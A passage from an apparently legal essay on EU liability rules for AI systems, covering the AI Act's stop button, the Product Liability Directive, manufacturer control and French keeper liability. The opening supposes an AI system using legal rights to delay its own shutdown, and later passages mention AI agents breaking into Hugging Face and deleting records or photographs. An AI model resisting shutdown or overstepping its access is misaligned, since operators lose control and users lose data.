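Bengio's concern is still reasonable, because rights could delay a shutdown even if they did not forbid it. A legal person can usually ask a judge to suspend an order while a case is heard. If an AI system had that right, it could keep running for days after its operators had decided to stop it. Asaro points out that it would also be unclear whether each running copy was a separate person or all the copies were one. If each copy could object separately, operators might have to go through a hearing for each one they wanted to stop.

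A law that gave AI systems some rights could keep those rights from delaying a shutdown by stating that people may always pause the systems first and argue afterwards. In the United States, Idaho and Utah have gone further and passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. Refusing rights to an AI system does not remove the risk of delay, however, because its human or corporate owner can still fight a shutdown in court, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon excluded its products.

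### The proposal to make operators liable

By 2020 the Parliament had turned away from the idea of electronic persons. In a resolution of 20 October that year, it took the position that AI systems have no legal personality and asked the Commission to make their "operators" liable. An attached draft regulation described two kinds of operator. A frontend operator benefits from using the system and has some control over its risk, like a bakery that sends out delivery robots. A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support, as the robots' maker might do from its own servers.

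Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other damage. Operators of other systems could have escaped liability by proving that they had chosen, monitored and updated those systems carefully. Neither group could have blamed the system's autonomy, an excuse that California's AB 316 also rules out.

The draft divided compensation among operators according to their degree of control. Suppose a bakery's robot causes €500,000 of harm, and a court decides that the maker had 70 percent of the control and the bakery 30 percent. The victim could demand the whole sum from either. If the bakery paid it, it could then recover €350,000 from the maker.

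The draft defined control as any action by an operator that influences how the system operates, which clearly includes stopping a robot remotely. But a company that held only the off switch would probably not have been a backend operator, because it would not have defined features or provided data.

The Commission did not adopt this plan. In 2022 it proposed a new law on defective products and a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove that a careless company had caused their loss. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Someone who accuses a company of carelessly leaving an AI system running must therefore rely mainly on national negligence rules.

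### The stop button in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. High-risk systems include many used for hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

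A safe state may require more than cutting the power. A delivery robot that loses power on a tram line stops in a dangerous place. Software that controls the chlorine in drinking water might need to hand control back to an engineer to halt safely.

This switch is mainly for the deployer, who must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Article 14 does not require the provider to keep a remote switch. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

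The AI Act provides for fines but not compensation to victims. The lack of a stop button could still support a victim's claim under the new product liability law.

### What the Product Liability Directive covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. Liability under it is strict, but an injured person must prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A directive sets out what each EU country's own law must achieve, and countries had until 9 December 2026 to put this one into effect. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service from that date, and the old rules continue to apply to earlier products.

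The new law treats software as a product. According to the recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the law, this is true whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and a company providing an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Information is not a product, so the rules do not apply to an e-book or to "the mere source code of software". It is unclear how a court would treat model weights published by themselves, which cannot run alone but largely determine what the finished system does.

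Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside any commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is responsible for the software's defects. A company that gives away a model to attract customers for its paid services might find it hard to claim the exemption.

Only human beings can claim, and only for certain losses:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
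- damage to property, unless its owner uses it exclusively for work
- the loss of data that its owner does not use for work

Hugging Face could not have claimed compensation for the break-in by OpenAI's agents because it is a company, and the bookkeeper's client could not have claimed for deleted invoices because they were business records. Someone whose agent destroyed years of family photographs might have a claim, unless the photographs could be restored from a backup for free.

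A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider, among other things, how the product might change as it learns. The recitals state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. A manufacturer therefore has a weak defence if it argues that it did not expect what its AI system did.

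A court must also consider whether a product designed to prevent damage has failed to do so. The example in the recitals is a smoke alarm, but the rule would also fit an emergency stop sold separately that fails to stop the machine.

Victims get some help with proof. If they present a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence such as logs and test results, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. Once Article 14 applies, the victim of a high-risk system with no stop button could use this presumption. The manufacturer could rebut it, for example by showing that a stop button would not have been appropriate. The victim would still have to show that the defect caused the injury, although a court presumes this too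 when the harm is typical of the defect.

The manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer.

### Manufacturer's control after sale

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. This defence made sense for kettles, because the manufacturer has no influence over a kettle once it leaves the factory. But software companies often change their products every few weeks.

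The Directive therefore limits the defence for anything within the "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control in either of two situations:

- It supplies, installs or modifies parts of the product, including software updates, or allows someone else to do so.
- It is able to supply software updates or upgrades, whether or not it does.

A manufacturer cannot use the defence if the defect comes from any of the following, provided that it was within the manufacturer's control:

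- a related service, such as the live traffic data that a navigation system needs
- software, including updates and upgrades
- the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe
- a substantial modification

A manufacturer is liable under the Directive if it could have provided a necessary update but did not, and the product becomes defective as a result and harms someone. This applies even though, according to the recitals, the Directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates. If the manufacturer supplied the update and the owner failed to install it, the manufacturer should not be liable for the missing update.

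Control also affects a separate defence, which protects a manufacturer that could not have discovered the defect with the best scientific knowledge available. If the product leaves the manufacturer's control at sale, this defence depends on what anyone could have known then. If the manufacturer keeps control, later knowledge counts too. A flaw that nobody could have found in 2027 may be easy to find in 2029, and a manufacturer that can still update the product should by then have found and fixed it. The law firm Reed Smith reports in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that Finland will continue to deny manufacturers this defence altogether.

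An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. Claims normally end ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten years, and an update or even an AI system's own continuous learning can count as one. A company that keeps improving a robot may therefore remain liable for it much longer than one that leaves it unchanged after the sale.

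### Which countries met the deadline

At least four of the EU's 27 countries passed the necessary laws before 9 December 2026. In a late-summer survey, Reed Smith counted three: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) reported in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the German rules would cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. Slovakia and the Netherlands were also well advanced in the summer and may have finished in time.

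Austria almost certainly missed the deadline. On 4 December, Januschewsky wrote in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that the government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

Victims generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until Austria passes its law, someone injured by an AI product there has to rely on the existing Austrian rules, although judges must interpret those in line with the Directive as far as they can. The victim might also sue the Austrian state for failing to pass the law on time, but that is a much slower way to get compensation.

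### A delivery robot two years after sale

Suppose a company sells a delivery robot to a bakery in Lyon on 1 March 2027, and France has put the Directive into effect by then. The maker can update the robot's software and stop it remotely. On 1 March 2029 the robot hits a cyclist, who breaks her hip and loses €40,000 in wages and medical costs. A rival company sells a similar robot but has no remote access to it after delivery.

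Whether each maker would have to pay depends on why the robot hit her.

| Cause of the accident | Maker that can update the robot | Maker that cannot reach the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The software never recognised bicycles in the dark | Liable, because the defect existed at sale | Liable for the same reason |
| The maker's update of January 2029 made the robot brake too late | Liable, because the update was within its control | Not applicable, since it sends no updates |
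| A new type of cargo bike appeared in 2028 and the software mistook it for a parked object | Probably liable, if the robot needed an update to stay safe | Perhaps not liable, if it proves that the robot was safe when sold |
| The bakery let the brakes wear out | Probably not liable, if it proves that the brakes were sound at sale | Probably not liable, on the same condition |

In the cargo bike example, both robots became less safe because the traffic around them changed. Only the maker that cannot send updates can rely on its robot having been safe in 2027. The cyclist might answer that people are entitled to expect a street robot to avoid unfamiliar objects, in which case the defect existed from the start.

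If a hacker had steered the robot into the cyclist by exploiting a flaw in its software, the maker would still be liable, provided the flaw made the robot less safe than people were entitled to expect. The hacker's involvement would not reduce the maker's liability. The court could reduce the cyclist's compensation if she had been careless herself, for instance by riding without lights.

Other laws limit the advantage that these rules seem to give a company that loses control of its products. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from 11 December 2027, requires manufacturers of most connected products to fix security flaws, normally for at least five years. A company that sold a connected robot after that date with no way to correct its software would probably break this law. If a security flaw had led to the cyclist's injury, she could then ask the court to presume that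 the robot was defective.

### Whether a remote off switch alone amounts to control

In the example, the maker has control because it can send updates, not because it has a remote off switch. To see whether a switch alone would give a maker control, suppose a third company can cut power to its robots' motors through a radio-controlled relay but cannot change their software.

The definition of "manufacturer's control" refers to supplying parts, modifying the product and being able to update it, but doesn't mention being able to stop it. The recitals also link control after sale to updates. So on the most natural reading, the relay does not give the company control of the robot's software, and the company could still argue that a defect arose after the sale.

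The cyclist could argue that stopping a robot modifies it. This seems strained for a temporary stop, since switching off a lamp does not modify it. Permanently disabling a robot would be closer to a modification, but only if the company had actually done it. Under the definition, the ability to supply updates counts even if the manufacturer never uses it, but a modification counts only if the manufacturer made it or allowed others to make it.

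She would have a better argument if the off switch itself had failed. The Directive defines a related service as a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. If the bakery bought a robot that someone could stop remotely, the service that sends the stop command probably meets this definition. The company supplies that service, so it is within the company's control. If the company's server broke down in February 2029, and the robot kept going when the bakery pressed "stop" on its app the next month, the company could not escape liability by pointing out that the service had worked in 2027.

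A court could also take the switch into account when deciding whether the robot was defective. It must consider all the circumstances, including when the product left the manufacturer's control, and people may reasonably expect more of a robot whose maker advertises round-the-clock monitoring with a remote stop. But the switch alone would not settle the question, because this argument would depend on what the company led people to expect.

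The Directive is less useful to the cyclist if the switch worked and nobody pressed it. Suppose the bakery neglected the robot's brakes and they wore out. The company's control room received an alarm at 10:00 that the robot was not slowing down properly, and the robot hit the cyclist at 10:20. The company probably has a defence under the Directive, even if it can also send updates, because the robot was safe when sold and the worn brakes are not software.

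The cyclist would then have to sue for carelessness under French law, which the Directive leaves in place. French courts can treat a failure to act as a fault more readily than English or American courts do. The company knew about the danger for twenty minutes and could have ended it in seconds, so her claim looks strong. If the company had no remote switch, she would have to argue that it should have telephoned the bakery.

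In practice, few companies will have an off switch without also being able to send updates. Remote off switches usually work through software, and a company that can send a stop command over the internet can often send new code the same way. Such a company is in the same position as the first maker, because the connection gives it control even if the company installed it only to stop the robot in an emergency.

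### The French keeper of a thing

The cyclist may have an easier claim against the bakery. Article 1242 of the French Civil Code makes people liable for damage caused by things in their keeping. She would not have to prove that the robot was defective or that the bakery was careless. The bakery could escape full liability only by showing an outside cause that it could neither foresee nor resist, and her own carelessness could reduce what it owed. (If the robot counts as a motor vehicle, a 1985 law on road accidents would apply instead, and it too can make the keeper liable.)

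France's highest civil court established this strict form of the rule in 1930, in a case about a lorry that had knocked down a girl. It defined the keeper in the *Franck* case of 1941. A doctor had lent his car to his son, and a thief stole it, then hit and killed a postman. The court held that the doctor was no longer the keeper, because the theft had deprived him of the car's use, direction and control. Courts still presume that the owner is the keeper, but an owner can rebut this by showing that someone else had all three.

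The bakery is very likely the keeper, because it uses the robot for its own business, decides where it goes, and can stop it, even though a computer program steers it. The maker's position is less clear. In a 1956 case about exploding oxygen cylinders, the court accepted that the keeping of a dangerous thing may be divided, so that one company is responsible for its internal structure and another for how people handle it. A similar division would make an AI company the keeper of the model and the bakery the keeper of the moving robot. But French courts do not let victims use the keeper rule against a manufacturer to get around product liability law, so a claim against the maker over a defect would normally have to follow the Directive.

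The rule is also harder to apply to an AI system without a body, because French lawyers disagree about whether software alone can be a "thing" in someone's keeping. If it can, the person running an agent on a home computer would be an obvious keeper, while someone who had published a model and could no longer affect the copies would not use or control them.

If a hacker took over the robot, the case could depend on whether the bakery could still switch it off. If the hacker had locked the bakery out completely, the bakery would be like the doctor whose car a thief had driven away, and the cyclist would have a claim against a hacker she might never identify. If the bakery could still stop the robot from its app, it would not have lost all control, and a court might decide that it was still the keeper or that it was careless not to use the switch. The switch would make the bakery easier to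 sue, but it could also have prevented the accident.
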